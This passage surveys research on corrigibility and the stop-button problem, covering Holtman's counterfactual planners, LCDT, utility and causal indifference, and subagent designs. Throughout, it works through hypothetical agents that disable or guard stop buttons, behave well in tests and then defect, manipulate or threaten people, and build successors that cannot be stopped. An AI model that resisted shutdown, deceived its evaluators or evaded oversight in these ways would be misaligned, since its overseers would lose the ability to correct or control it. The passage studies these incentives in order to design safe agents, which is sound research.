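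Each variable has its diagram's label as a subscript, so S_f is the score in the ordinary game and S_c is the score with the altered die. Without the subscripts, "the probability of scoring 12" would be ambiguous, since it is 1/36 in f and 1/6 in c. A leak would occur if a player worked out 1/6 for the altered game and then used it to bet on the ordinary one.

Subscripts also allow statements about both worlds at once, such as P(S_c > S_f) = 5/6. This probability assumes that the green die falls the same way in both worlds, so the altered game has the higher score unless the ordinary red die also shows 6. The diagrams do not include that assumption. If the player threw the green die separately in each world, the probability would be 20/27, or about 0.74. A planner can ignore whether the throws are shared because it compares actions within a single world, and the average score is 7 in f and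 9.5 in c either way.

Fixing the red die at 6 is the same as the intervention do(red die = 6). Holtman avoids that notation because it does not suit the more complicated worlds he needs, where he also moves arrows and deletes nodes.

### The learning world and the planning world

The learning world is the one the agent acts in. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability S(s′, s, a). (From here on, S stands for these true dynamics, not a dice score.) The agent adds the triple (s′, s, a) to its observational record. A learning system turns the record into a function L that approximates S. Holtman calls the learning "reasonable" if, after some time, L becomes and remains a good enough approximation by whatever test suits the application.

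At every step, the agent builds a new planning world that starts in the agent's current state and develops according to L. A reward function R scores each step in the planning world, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. An agent definition then specifies that, in the learning world, the agent takes the action that the best planning-world policy gives for the current state.

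If the planning world is as accurate as the agent's learning allows, Holtman calls the agent a factual planner. A delivery agent of this kind might go through one step as follows:

1. It reads the current state: the van is at the depot, it is nine o'clock, and the pass is open.
2. It computes L from its record of earlier trips.
3. It builds a planning world that starts in this state and tries out policies there. Under one policy the van crosses the pass and arrives by noon, and under another it takes the valley road and arrives at three.
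4. It finds that the best policy starts with taking the pass.
5. It discards the planning world and sends the actual van over the pass.
6. A tyre bursts, and the van arrives at one.
7. It adds the starting state, the action and the one o'clock arrival to its record.

The agent never records the imagined noon arrival. The planning world affects the learning world only through the agent's choice of action, and the agent then records what actually happened. A designer can therefore make the planning world false without teaching the agent anything false. If the pass never closed in the planning world, the agent might drive up to a barrier, but it would then record the barrier, and L would still predict closures the next day.

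The planning world still affects which facts the agent records. An agent that never plans to take the pass never learns how long the drive takes, so Holtman lets his agents explore at random. The separation also doesn't restrict what the record contains at the start. Holtman allows it to begin with observations from a simulator, a practice that "When imagined experience is stored with real experience" examines.

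### Looking only N steps ahead

The simplest of Holtman's false planning worlds ends early. His short-horizon agent acts indefinitely but plans as if nothing counted after N steps.

Suppose the delivery agent can spend today widening a mountain track, which costs 5 and saves 1 on every later day. If the agent plans over five days, including today, it counts a cost of 5 and a saving of 4, so it leaves the track alone. Tomorrow it plans over the next five days and reaches the same conclusion, and this can continue for years. The agent never comes to believe that the world ends after five days. Its L can describe the sixth day, and when that day comes, the agent records it like any other.

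Holtman expects this to make oversight easier, since the agent will not invest in new capabilities whose benefits arrive only after N steps. Mistakes in R about the distant future also do no immediate harm. However, the agent misses good investments, such as a track that would pay for itself within a week. N is also hard to choose. Shimi and Hubinger (2021) point out in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that an agent with too short a horizon may be too stupid to compete, while one with too long a horizon may still be deceptive.

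Researchers have continued to work on short horizons. Filan (2025) interviews David Lindner of Google DeepMind about "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (MONA), which is meant to stop agents from gaming their rewards over several steps. It optimises each action using a person's judgement of whether that action is generally good. The person can look further ahead than the agent, so she might approve of widening the track. MONA does not test Holtman's two-world design, but it suggests a way to recover some of the value lost by using a short horizon.

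### The stop button

People who give a powerful agent a reward function will probably get something wrong, so they will want a button that stops the agent. But the agent may have a reason to disable the button. Suppose the delivery agent expects to make 20 more deliveries worth 1 each, and there is a 0.3 probability that someone will press the button before the first. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 20 = 14 if it leaves the button alone and 19 if it gives up one delivery to disable the button. So a factual planner that knows what the button does will disable it, even though R has no term for the button.

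This is the stop-button problem, or off-switch problem. It is a central example in research on corrigibility, which aims to build agents that let people correct them. Rewarding the agent for stopping may give it a reason to get itself stopped. The indifference methods in "Acting on a premise the agent knows to be false" try to balance this incentive against the incentive to avoid being stopped.

Holtman's solution gives the agent two operating modes in the learning world, "go" and "stop". In "go" it follows its plan. Pressing the button switches it to "stop", and it does nothing from then on, though Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown policy. The planning world has no modes, so the van there keeps delivering even if someone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 20 and disabling it 19, so the agent leaves it alone. If someone presses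 the real button, the van still stops.

The agent can know all about the button, and L may correctly predict that someone will press it within the hour. In an online discussion of the design, Holtman compares this with building a button without telling the agent. A curious agent would eventually find the button, and safety would then depend on what it did next.

Learning more about the world does not correct the false premise either. S describes how the agent's surroundings respond to each action, and the button changes which actions the agent's computer sends out but not those responses. An agent that learned S perfectly would therefore still plan in a world where it could keep acting after someone pressed the button. One reader doubted that anyone could find the idea "I get turned off" in a large learned model, or keep the model from relearning it once it was deleted. Holtman answered that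 his design avoids this search because the programmer writes the outer structure of the planning world by hand, including the rule that the planner always gets to act, and the learning system fills in only how one state leads to the next.

The agent also stops after a fixed time, or when its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a limit. Holtman treats a very high expected utility as a sign that the agent has become too powerful. This check means that the actual agent receives an expected utility from the planning world as well as an action. This doesn't mix counterfactual and actual reasoning, because the check uses the expected utility only as a measure of how much the agent could achieve if nobody stopped it.

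A drawback of the false premise is that the agent doesn't prepare to be stopped. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to unload gas cylinders in the middle of the road when it sees a technician walking towards the button. In its planning world, the agent will be there to clear the cylinders away, so it starts unloading. A shutdown policy could help, but only if the programmer had foreseen this kind of situation.

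A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the button stands between it and more reward, and would remove it. Holtman replies that this treats two agents as one. Only the planning-world agent maximises R, while the learning-world agent performs the action the plan produces. If we insist that the learning-world agent have a reward function, it can be one that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what its program prescribes. Holtman notes that we can make any behaviour look rational by inventing such a function, so the function is not evidence of safety. The reply answers the objection for the specified agent, but the safety of an actual machine depends on whether it follows the specification.

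### How the button can matter again

Holtman's agent has no direct reason to protect the button if L matches S, but L may be wrong. In the online discussion, he imagines an agent whose L predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy its paperclip factory. There are no explosives, but in the planning world a press ends production, so the agent has a reason to guard the button. This is an ordinary false belief that better evidence would correct, but the agent may act before it gets that evidence. Holtman therefore wants the agent to start with an L that is already fairly accurate.

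Another kind of error would restore the link that the designer removed. Each entry in the record shows what the agent did in some state, so a learning system could use the record to build a model M of the agent. Suppose L then predicted what happens next partly from the action M predicts, and not just from the action the agent is considering. The planning world would then contain something like the actual agent, which does stop when someone presses the button. In one of Holtman's formulas, L uses the considered action half the time and M's action the other half. The delivery van would then make only about half of its deliveries after a press, so leaving the button alone would be worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17, which is less than disabling it. If L always used M's action, the agent's choice would make no difference in the planning world, and Holtman expects the agent would freeze.

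The record alone cannot rule out an L that ignores the agent's actions. Suppose the delivery agent has always taken the pass when it was open and the valley road when the pass was closed. An L that predicts arrival at noon whenever the pass is open and at three o'clock whenever it is closed fits every entry. But in a planning world built from this L, a van that takes the valley road while the pass is open also arrives at noon. Holtman's standard of reasonable learning excludes this L because it requires good predictions for every combination of state and action. The record contains only the combinations the agent has tried. Holtman relies on random exploration to add others and on a preference for simpler functions, and he thinks these will usually be enough.

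None of Holtman's agents uses M to build a planning world, so they can suppose any action without contradicting a fact about their own program. This lets them avoid the error that the agent makes in the five-and-ten problem. Keeping self-knowledge out is harder when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, as any realistic agent does. It must estimate the current state from its sensors, and the estimate may include its own computer, which it might have observed or read about in design documents on the internet. For such agents, Holtman's standard compares predicted sensor readings with actual ones, and he acknowledges that this does not exclude self-knowledge.

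An accurate model of the computer creates another danger, because the planner assumes it can keep acting whatever happens to that computer. Holtman describes an agent whose reward is the number of paperclips a sensor reports to its computer. The agent could raise this number by tampering with the part of the computer that receives the report. In the planning world, it would be mostly indifferent to the parts that do its reasoning, so it might push some of them aside and crash the actual computer.

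Holtman's remedies include a cap on the reward and alarms around the computer. Suppose the penalty for setting off an alarm is 200 times the most that tampering could gain. Even a plan with only a 1% chance of setting off the alarm then has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200 = 2 times that gain, so it isn't worth trying. This works only if L predicts the alarms accurately.

### People in the planning world

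The agent may also have indirect reasons to control the button. Holtman imagines an agent that considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. Pressing the button would not stop the agent in the planning world, but the people there are modelled on real people, who would try to press it. L may therefore predict that the threats will work better if the agent blocks access to the button first. If people always reach the button in time in the planning world, the agent has no reason to try to block them. If the agent has a good chance of getting there first, it may race people to the button in the actual world too. The limit on expected utility might stop it before then, which Holtman describes as the lucky case.

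People in a planning world can also behave differently from real people because something they rely on doesn't work there. Another of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. A factual planner would have a strong reason to take over the terminal, because it could either make 10 paperclips for a reward of 10 or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step. Holtman removes this incentive by building a planning world where the current reward function scores every future step, no matter what anyone types.

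As a result, the people in this planning world have a terminal that does nothing. Holtman had earlier simulated an agent that behaves identically. In one simulation, the people in the planning world physically attacked the agent because they had no working terminal. The agent chooses its actual actions from plans that account for such attacks, although real people can use the terminal and have less reason to attack. Holtman describes the effects on the agent's actual behaviour as complex and counter-intuitive.

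In this case the agent has not formed a false belief about real people, and its record stays accurate. Keeping the two worlds apart protects what the agent learns, but an action that suits the planning world may still not suit the actual one. Holtman also considers making the false world safer by giving the people in it powerful weapons, so that the agent is less willing to start a fight. He warns that this might make the agent with the terminal more dangerous.

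The agent may also build a second agent to help with its task. It has no reason to give this helper a stop button, because the button does nothing useful in the planning world, so pressing the original button would stop only the first agent. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved.

### Agents that assume they influence nobody

Shimi and Hubinger propose a different false model, LCDT or "lonely" causal decision theory, intended to prevent deception. Before deciding, an LCDT agent takes a causal model of its situation, finds every causal path from its action to another agent's decision or its own future decisions, and cuts the last link in each. It then predicts what the others will do from a fixed guess about its own action, and keeps that prediction whichever action it is considering. It makes the cuts only for deciding, so it can still learn from an accurate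 model in which its actions do influence people.

An agent that assumes it can't influence its overseer sees no benefit in misleading him. Shimi and Hubinger illustrate this with an agent that cannot tell whether it is in a test or in actual use. It can cooperate or defect. In the test, defecting is worth 1 and ends the run, while cooperating is worth nothing but lets the agent continue. In actual use, defecting is worth 4 and cooperating nothing. With one test followed by one real decision, an agent that defects with probability d gets

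d + 4(1 − d)d = 5d − 4d²

on average. This is highest when d is 5/8, so an agent that maximises it will sometimes behave well in the test and defect later. The LCDT agent assumes that its behaviour in the test has no influence on the overseer, so only the second decision matters to it. It always defects, and its developers find out during testing.

The assumption also rules out harmless influence. An LCDT agent would not ask someone to open a door, because it assumes asking makes no difference. Shimi and Hubinger would mainly use such agents to imitate other systems, such as a simulated group of people who consult one another. The agent then only has to match what the group would do, without influencing anyone.

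LCDT also needs a model that labels agents as agents. If the model represented a person as a collection of parts that were not agents, LCDT would allow the agent to deceive that person. Holtman's stop-button agent does not need these labels, because he changes only the agent's own place in the diagram, which the programmer draws by hand. In the online discussion of LCDT, Holtman classifies it as a form of counterfactual planning, because the agent plans in an edited model and acts in the actual world.

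### The burnt kite

In the same discussion, Joe Collman objects that an LCDT agent has to plan in an incoherent world. He imagines an agent that can either greet a man flying a kite or burn the kite. The agent expects the man to move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, each with probability 1/3. When it considers burning the kite, it must keep these probabilities, because it assumes it cannot influence the man's decision. Collman says such an agent could be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the man is still flying it.

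He argues that the problem is general, because almost anything an agent does changes what other agents can do. An LCDT agent must therefore believe either that its actions have no effects or that the world is in an incoherent state. Hubinger accepts the incoherence, since it appears only when the agent decides and does not affect what it learns, and he asks what harm it would do. Collman suggests that the agent might delete itself to free disk space because it assumes its future self will act the same way regardless, which is the same mistake the paperclip agent makes when it dismantles its own computer. Hubinger replies that the agent would do this in training too, where its developers could see and correct it, but this answer covers only the harmful actions that come up in training.

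Holtman replies that the edited model is strange but not contradictory. Once the kite has burnt, "move the kite left" produces a man who mimes flying a kite. The causal model can still calculate what follows and give every action a score. However, Holtman concedes that the score may be a poor guide, and that a bad enough world model leads to bad decisions. He thinks his own planning worlds are more coherent than LCDT's because they change only the software in the agent's computer, and a computer could actually run different software.

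Holtman's reply shows that the agent will not break down. A causal model with cut links gives one definite set of predictions for each action, so the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem cannot arise. Collman agrees that the model is internally coherent. By "incoherent" he means that it does not correspond to any set of possible real worlds, and the reply doesn't remove his concern that an agent shouldn't act on the scores such a model produces.

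Collman's disk-space example shows how arbitrary the scores can be. If the designer draws an arrow straight from "delete yourself" to "free space", deleting itself looks useful to the agent. If the arrow instead passes through "space used by my future self", which counts as part of another agent, the agent cuts the link and sees no benefit. Both diagrams describe the same computer and give the same answer before the cut.

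Collman also suggests a possible repair, in which the designer places any change in other people's options immediately after the agent's action in the diagram, makes all later effects depend on that change, and treats it as part of those people's decisions. When the agent considers burning the kite, it also cuts the link to the loss of the kite and predicts that the kite will not burn. The planning world makes sense again, but the agent now expects most of its actions to do almost nothing.

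## Acting on a premise the agent knows to be false

Holtman puts the false premise in the model the agent plans with. A designer can instead give the agent one accurate model and put the premise in its utility function, so that the agent acts as if the premise were true without believing it. Indifference methods work this way. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists three aims for them. A designer may want a reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to make that event more or less likely. She may want to switch the agent from one reward to another as though it had not expected the switch. Or she may want "effective disbelief", where the agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen.

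Armstrong's construction for the last of these needs an event X that the agent cannot influence. The agent gets a constant C if X does not happen, and its ordinary utility if X does. Writing u for a plan's expected utility given X, the agent maximises

P(not X) × C + P(X) × u.

The first term is the same for every plan, so the ranking depends only on u. Suppose X has a probability of 0.001, C is 3, and two plans are worth 8 and 5 if X happens. The totals are

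0.999 × 3 + 0.001 × 8 = 3.005

0.999 × 3 + 0.001 × 5 = 3.002,

and the agent takes the first plan, as it would if X were certain. It still believes that the odds against X are 999 to 1. But neither total depends on what the plans do when X fails to happen. If the first plan would wreck the van in that case, its total would still be 3.005.

Armstrong illustrates this with a signal that travels down a wire through a noisy gas. A second machine at the far end turns on only if it receives one particular 100-digit binary code, which the designers send. The random motion of the gas has a minute chance of replacing the signal with a random one, an event Armstrong calls a thermodynamic miracle. The agent's utility is constant unless this happens. A random signal would match the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent acts as if the second machine will almost certainly stay off, even though it expects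 the machine to turn on.

When the code arrives, the agent begins to care only about worlds where the gas overwrote the code with an identical one, so it abandons its earlier plans and acts as if the machine is on. It knew all along that it would probably have to do this.

The event X that the agent supposes has to be random noise. If X were "the pass stays open all January", the agent would infer a mild winter to explain it and plan for that winter. Random motion in a gas has no such explanation, so supposing it changes what the agent expects afterwards but not what it believes about the past.

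In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that turns against people. To make the AI indifferent to the explosion, the designer takes the utility of every world where it happens, subtracts the average utility of such worlds, and adds the average for worlds with the same history but no explosion. The probability of an explosion then has no effect on what the AI does up to that moment. Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement to determine whether the explosion happens, partly because the measurement's probability stays constant. If the AI could work out the result beforehand, the adjustment might also require dividing zero by zero.

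### Compensating the agent for a press

The delivery agent would give up one of its 20 remaining deliveries to disable its stop button. If it received a reward of 20 when the button was pressed, it would leave the button alone, since it would only lose a delivery by disabling it.

The reward for shutting down has to be the right size, however. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an agent will accept a loss to prevent the button from being pressed if the reward is too low, and to get it pressed if the reward is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make people press it. The right size also changes with the agent's prospects, for example if it wins a lottery. Timing matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent whose reward for shutting down is whatever it would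 have expected once it had reached a place where someone could press the button. That agent may still take a route that avoids such places.

Soares and colleagues therefore make the payment depend on what the agent has done. The agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function N and a shutdown utility function S. Without a press it gets N. After a press it gets S plus a correction for its first action a:

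f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The correction adds the value the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The expected value is then the same with or without a press. The agent's first action fixes the correction before the agent sees a press, so S is the only term it can still increase, and it shuts down.

Before that, the agent values each action a at E[N | no press, a]. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses exactly as one with utility function N would if certain that nobody would press the button. This holds however accurate the agent's actual beliefs about the button are.

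### Managing the news

The agent's formula conditions on the button not being pressed, so the agent can raise its expected value by arranging for the button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. In an example from Soares and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin, and N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, E[N | no press] is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and E[N | no press] rises to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

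The agent doesn't believe that the arm affects the coin. It expects tails half the time, and expects to shut down when that happens. But in that case its utility function assigns the utility it would have expected without a press, which is 10.

By the same reasoning, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button when a coin landed heads. If people tended to shut the agent down whenever it got what it wanted, it would have a reason to change those people. If it had no access to the button, it might commit to causing damage after every disappointment so that someone would press the button. Soares and colleagues compare this behavior to managing the news, which critics say evidential decision theory recommends, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem.

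Fixing the probability of a press doesn't solve the problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online survey of these methods, considers an agent that always gives N a weight of 0.75 and S a weight of 0.25, but conditions on the button's state when evaluating each. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, which is very bad according to N. If the agent commits itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, it then acts as if the probability of a hit were only 25%. Similarly, if it commits itself to pressing the button if and only if a lottery ticket loses, it acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

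### Setting the button by hand

The remedy is to intervene on the button instead of conditioning on it. If the agent supposes do(no press), it cuts the link from the arm to the button, and the coin is worth 5 with or without the arm. A common version of this method weighs both states of the button:

q × E[N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[S | do(press)],

where q is a fixed number. Since S counts in every decision, the agent also has a reason to prepare for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this approach causal indifference and credit it to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

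Taylor shows how to build such an agent without giving it a false belief. Someone rolls a three-sided die that the agent cannot see. With a tiny probability ε it lands on a, and a hidden mechanism keeps the button up whatever anyone does to it. With the same probability it lands on b, and a mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility is q × N on a, (1 − q) × S on b, and zero otherwise. This is Armstrong's construction with two rare events, one for each state of the button.

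Suppose q is ½. Until the time when the button is either pressed or not, the agent maximises the average of N and S, gathers resources, and puts off important decisions until it knows which function will apply. Then it checks whether the button has been pressed and follows N or S accordingly. It has no reason to push the button or guard it, because physical force on the button has no effect in the only worlds that affect its choices.

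### Taylor's two problems

Taylor's first objection to this design is that the agent makes bad bets. Suppose a person is reaching for the button, so that a press is 90% likely. Somebody offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the button stays up, so the ticket is worth 0.1. The agent gives weight only to worlds in which the die has decided the button's state, and it weights the two states equally. If N and S assign the same value to money, the agent will pay up to 0.5 for the ticket. If it pays 0.4, it loses 0.3 on average.

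The agent can calculate this loss, but nearly all of it falls in worlds where neither mechanism acts, and there the agent's utility is zero whatever it does. The mistake is also specific to tickets that depend on the link between the push and the button going down. The agent would pay only 0.1 for a ticket on whether anyone would push the button, because the die has no connection with what people do.

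Her second objection is that if the button fails and stays up when people push it, they may try to stop the agent with bombs, which would reduce N. The agent cares about exactly these worlds, so it has a reason to prevent the bombing, perhaps by manipulating people.

Suppose the delivery agent has 20 deliveries left, and a technician will push its button with probability 0.9. If he pushes the button and it stays up, he will slash the van's tyres. In the worlds where the die keeps the button up, the agent therefore expects 0.1 × 20 = 2 deliveries. It can raise this to 19 by giving up one delivery to lock the technician out of the garage. The actual button almost certainly works, so he would have no need to slash the tyres, but the agent locks him out anyway. People could promise not to use bombs if the button failed, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

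The agent also ignores warnings. In another example from the same online discussions, someone tosses a fair coin, the agent makes either a staple or a paperclip, and then someone presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it is not, and the other combinations are worth nothing. An agent that sees the coin should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

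An agent that sets the button by hand gives each state a weight of ½, whatever the coin shows. It values a paperclip at ½ × 2 = 1 and a staple at ½ × 1 = 0.5, so it always makes paperclips and gets an average value of 1.

One reader thought this was the right behaviour, since the coin matters only through the button and the designers wanted the agent to ignore that connection. The reply was that the designers also want the agent to begin shutting down safely if it sees people reaching for the button, before it does more damage. The do() version stops the agent from trying to influence the button, but doesn't make it begin shutting down early.

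### Two subagents

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed dividing the agent into two subagents. One maximises the normal utility function on the supposition do(no press), and the other maximises the shutdown function on the supposition do(press). Both must approve each action; otherwise, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

Each subagent plans as if the button were certain to end up in its favour. Both therefore accept a bet in which the button's state decides which subagent controls the agent afterwards, because each expects to give up nothing. As a result, the agent shuts down if the button is pressed and carries on otherwise. The shutdown subagent should also veto any plan to build a machine that could not be shut down. Neither subagent has a reason to interfere with the button, since each assumes that nothing can influence it.

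This agent would also bet that a push has no effect on the button. One suggested patch adds a third subagent that has the accurate world model, makes money by trading against the other two, and doesn't care what the whole agent does. The trading should correct the probabilities. But subagents that lose bets also lose influence, and it is an open question whether adding the third subagent would restore an incentive to interfere with the button.

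Another reader objected that the subagents could agree to interfere anyway. In his example, three cases are equally likely. In the first the button is pressed, in the second it isn't, and both subagents get nothing in either case. In the third, the agent wins a lottery that gives it control of the button, which is worth 6 to the normal subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The subagents have to decide what to do with the button if the agent wins.

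| If the agent wins, it | Normal subagent, given no press | Shutdown subagent, given a press |
|---|---|---|
| presses the button | 0 | (0 − 6)/2 = −3 |
| leaves the button up | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 | 0 |

Both subagents do better if the agent leaves the button up, so they agree that it should. But these figures come from conditioning on the button's state. A subagent that instead reasons by intervening on the button's state counts all three cases whatever the agreement says. If the payoffs stay the same, the normal subagent expects 6/3 = 2 and the shutdown subagent −2 under either agreement, so neither gains from making one. The reader accepted that his example had assumed conditioning.

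Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent has no reason to keep the button working or its operators alive. It may also want to keep people away from the button, because both subagents have bet everything on the button's state and a person might interfere with the reading by cutting a wire or blocking a camera. If the default action is to do nothing, and that is the best result for the shutdown subagent, it will veto everything else.

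### A premise that the evidence contradicts

Some readers doubted that the subagents could reason properly. After a person has visibly pressed the button, the normal subagent must keep planning from the premise that the button is up. One reader objected that the subagent would then be operating in a world where it believes a contradiction. The reply was that every causal decision theorist does something similar when she uses a model she has altered by hand to evaluate an action she won't take. The alteration is part of her planning method, not one of her beliefs. The model may still be a poor guide to action, as with LCDT and the burnt kite.

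It's harder to be sure that a learning agent would keep the alteration. Wentworth and Lorell list this as an unsolved problem, because a subagent that learns more may represent the button in new terms, and the hand-made premise may then no longer apply.

A related proposal tries to use training to instil the premise. The agent practises in simulations where the designer sets by hand whether people want to stop it. In half the simulations, people want to stop the agent whatever it has done, and it gets rewarded for letting them. In the other half, they don't want to stop it, and it gets rewarded for its ordinary task. A critic objected that a capable agent would learn to check which kind of simulation it was in. In the actual world it would find that nobody was setting people's wishes by hand, a case its training would not have covered. The proposer replied that setting a variable to the value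 it already has changes nothing, so if people actually want to stop the agent, its situation matches one it has practised. The critic wasn't persuaded, because agents often apply what they learn in ways that their training never rewarded.

Simple learners can keep a false premise indefinitely. Arbital describes work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on Q-learning, which estimates how good each situation is by assuming that the agent will take the best available action from then on. If people repeatedly interrupt such an agent and force it to do nothing, it may learn that doing nothing brings little reward, but it doesn't learn that the situation itself is bad, so it has no reason to avoid places where people interrupt it. A similar method, SARSA, learns from the actions the agent actually took, including interruptions, so it may learn to avoid those places unless someone modifies it. The Q-learner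 keeps its premise because it can't represent an interruption, and according to Arbital, a generally intelligent agent probably wouldn't have this limitation.

### Agents that build other agents

Soares and colleagues found that their compensated agent has no reason to make its successors stoppable. Suppose the delivery agent is writing the software for a second van. Connecting that van to the stop button would mean 0.01 fewer deliveries. If the van isn't connected and someone presses the button, S falls to −1,000.

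| | N, given no press | S, given a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects the van | 19.99 | 0 | 19.99 | 19.99 |
| Does not connect it | 20 | −1,000 | 1,020 | 20 |

The correction subtracts the expected value of S, so it fully offsets the disaster, and the agent leaves the van unconnected to save 0.01. A larger penalty would not change this, since the correction would grow with it. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

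The do() version has no correction term, so the disaster counts in the agent's calculation. If q is ½, connecting the van is worth ½ × 19.99 + ½ × 0, or about 10, and leaving it unconnected is worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 1,000, or −490. Carey and Everitt agree that causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that would resist it.

Holtman (2019) had tried to solve the problem with correction terms in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. He adds a safety layer to an agent's utility function and claims to prove that it works in a large class of "non-hostile universes". He also claims that the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer.

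Wentworth, who had spent about an hour on the paper, disputed this in the discussion of his own proposal. He took up Holtman's example of an agent that makes petrol cars until someone presses a button and electric cars afterwards. Suppose the agent can build one of two machines. Both make one petrol car per step, but only one switches to electric cars after a press. Wentworth argued that before a press, the agent behaves as if it would always want petrol cars, so it prefers the machine that ignores the button. A defender of Holtman replied that the agent was indifferent between the machines. The defender also pointed to Holtman's simulator, in which an agent could build successors that resist shutdown but did not.

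Their disagreement depends on what the agent supposes. Say the machines run for ten steps and someone will press the button after five. If the agent supposes that no one will press it, it expects both machines to make ten petrol cars and is indifferent between them. If it supposes only that its own goal will never change, it still expects the press. The obedient machine then makes five petrol cars and the other makes ten, so the agent builds the one that ignores the button. The defender offered to simulate any case Wentworth could specify, and Wentworth specified this one, but neither had changed his mind by the end of the exchange. Even indifference would be poor protection, because any small saving would then determine which machine the agent builds, as it did with the second van.

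### An impossibility proof

An agent meant to be indifferent to some event may be unable to avoid bad bets. A proof posted online starts from two conditions that seem reasonable for such an agent. To bet sensibly, the agent must prefer the plan with the higher expected utility when two plans make the event equally likely. To be indifferent, it must prefer a plan that is better than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, however the plans affect the event's probability. The proof shows that an agent that meets both conditions will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

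In its example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting. He is also eloquent and wants peace, and he often persuades the king he visits to surrender.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Worth if Northland wins | Worth if Southland wins | Expected worth |
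|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The agent's preferences form a cycle. Once the courier's destination is settled, sensible betting favours betting against that country, because that bet is worth 0.8 instead of 0.1. But once the bet is settled, indifference favours sending him to the country the agent is betting on, because this saves the fee whoever wins.

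An ordinary agent meets the first condition but violates the second, because it pays the fee to have the courier make its bet come true. An agent that gives each side's victory a fixed weight of ½, as Taylor's agent does with the button, meets the second condition but violates the first. It values the two cheap bets at 0.5 and the other two at 0.4, so it picks a bet that is actually worth 0.1.

The proof doesn't rule out a safe agent, since a safe agent could break one of the conditions in limited and harmless ways. One reader doubted that the betting condition was desirable. He described an AI that could raise human intelligence through careful, open research, or release a virus that raised it sooner and also made people love the AI. People are almost equally unlikely to press the button either way, so the condition favours the virus. It compares only the probabilities of a press, and ignores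 whether people have no reason to press the button or the AI has altered them so that they never will. The reader concluded that a solution would need counterfactuals after all.

### Judging what the agent does

Carey and Everitt leave open how the agent reasons and define safe behaviour directly. In their running example, a chatbot wants to keep a person talking. It can influence whether she tells it to stop, and it can disobey her, for instance by opening a new window. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

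- It is obedient, meaning that it would certainly shut down, along with any agents it had created, if somebody intervened to give the instruction.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, so that she asks for a shutdown whenever she would expect to be better off with one.
- It is cautious, so that shutting it down would not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. Otherwise it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

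Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent has a non-negative expected value for the person. The first condition is counterfactual, because it covers an instruction that she might never give. But the people who evaluate the agent are the ones who suppose that she gives it, and the agent itself can plan with the actual probabilities. Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep her properly informed, and the second condition addresses that gap. The definition allows some manipulation if the agent makes up for it, say by curing cancer. It also requires constant supervision and doesn't provide a way to build the agent. Carey and Everitt do present one algorithm, but it relies on concepts such as vigilance and caution that a designer would have to approximate.

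Some recent proposals don't require the agent to act on a false premise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent several utility functions in strict order, and the agent uses each one only to break ties in those above it. A function near the top concerns whether the agent's policy changes the predicted chance that a shutdown would succeed. The task comes last, so success at it can't outweigh tampering with the shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The paper claims that this method meets all of the 2015 requirements except the one about successor agents, and it offers an extension to address that one.

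Researchers have not agreed on a solution to the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He assumes, among other things, that an agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about tampering with its shutdown button only because of the prospects this gives it. If such an agent prefers some prospect it expects without a press to one it expects after a press, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably press the button itself. One response is to reject the assumption about tampering, so that the agent can object to tampering as such. Thornley has proposed agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions his proposal but still lists designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction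 as an unsolved problem.

### Correct beliefs and wrong weights

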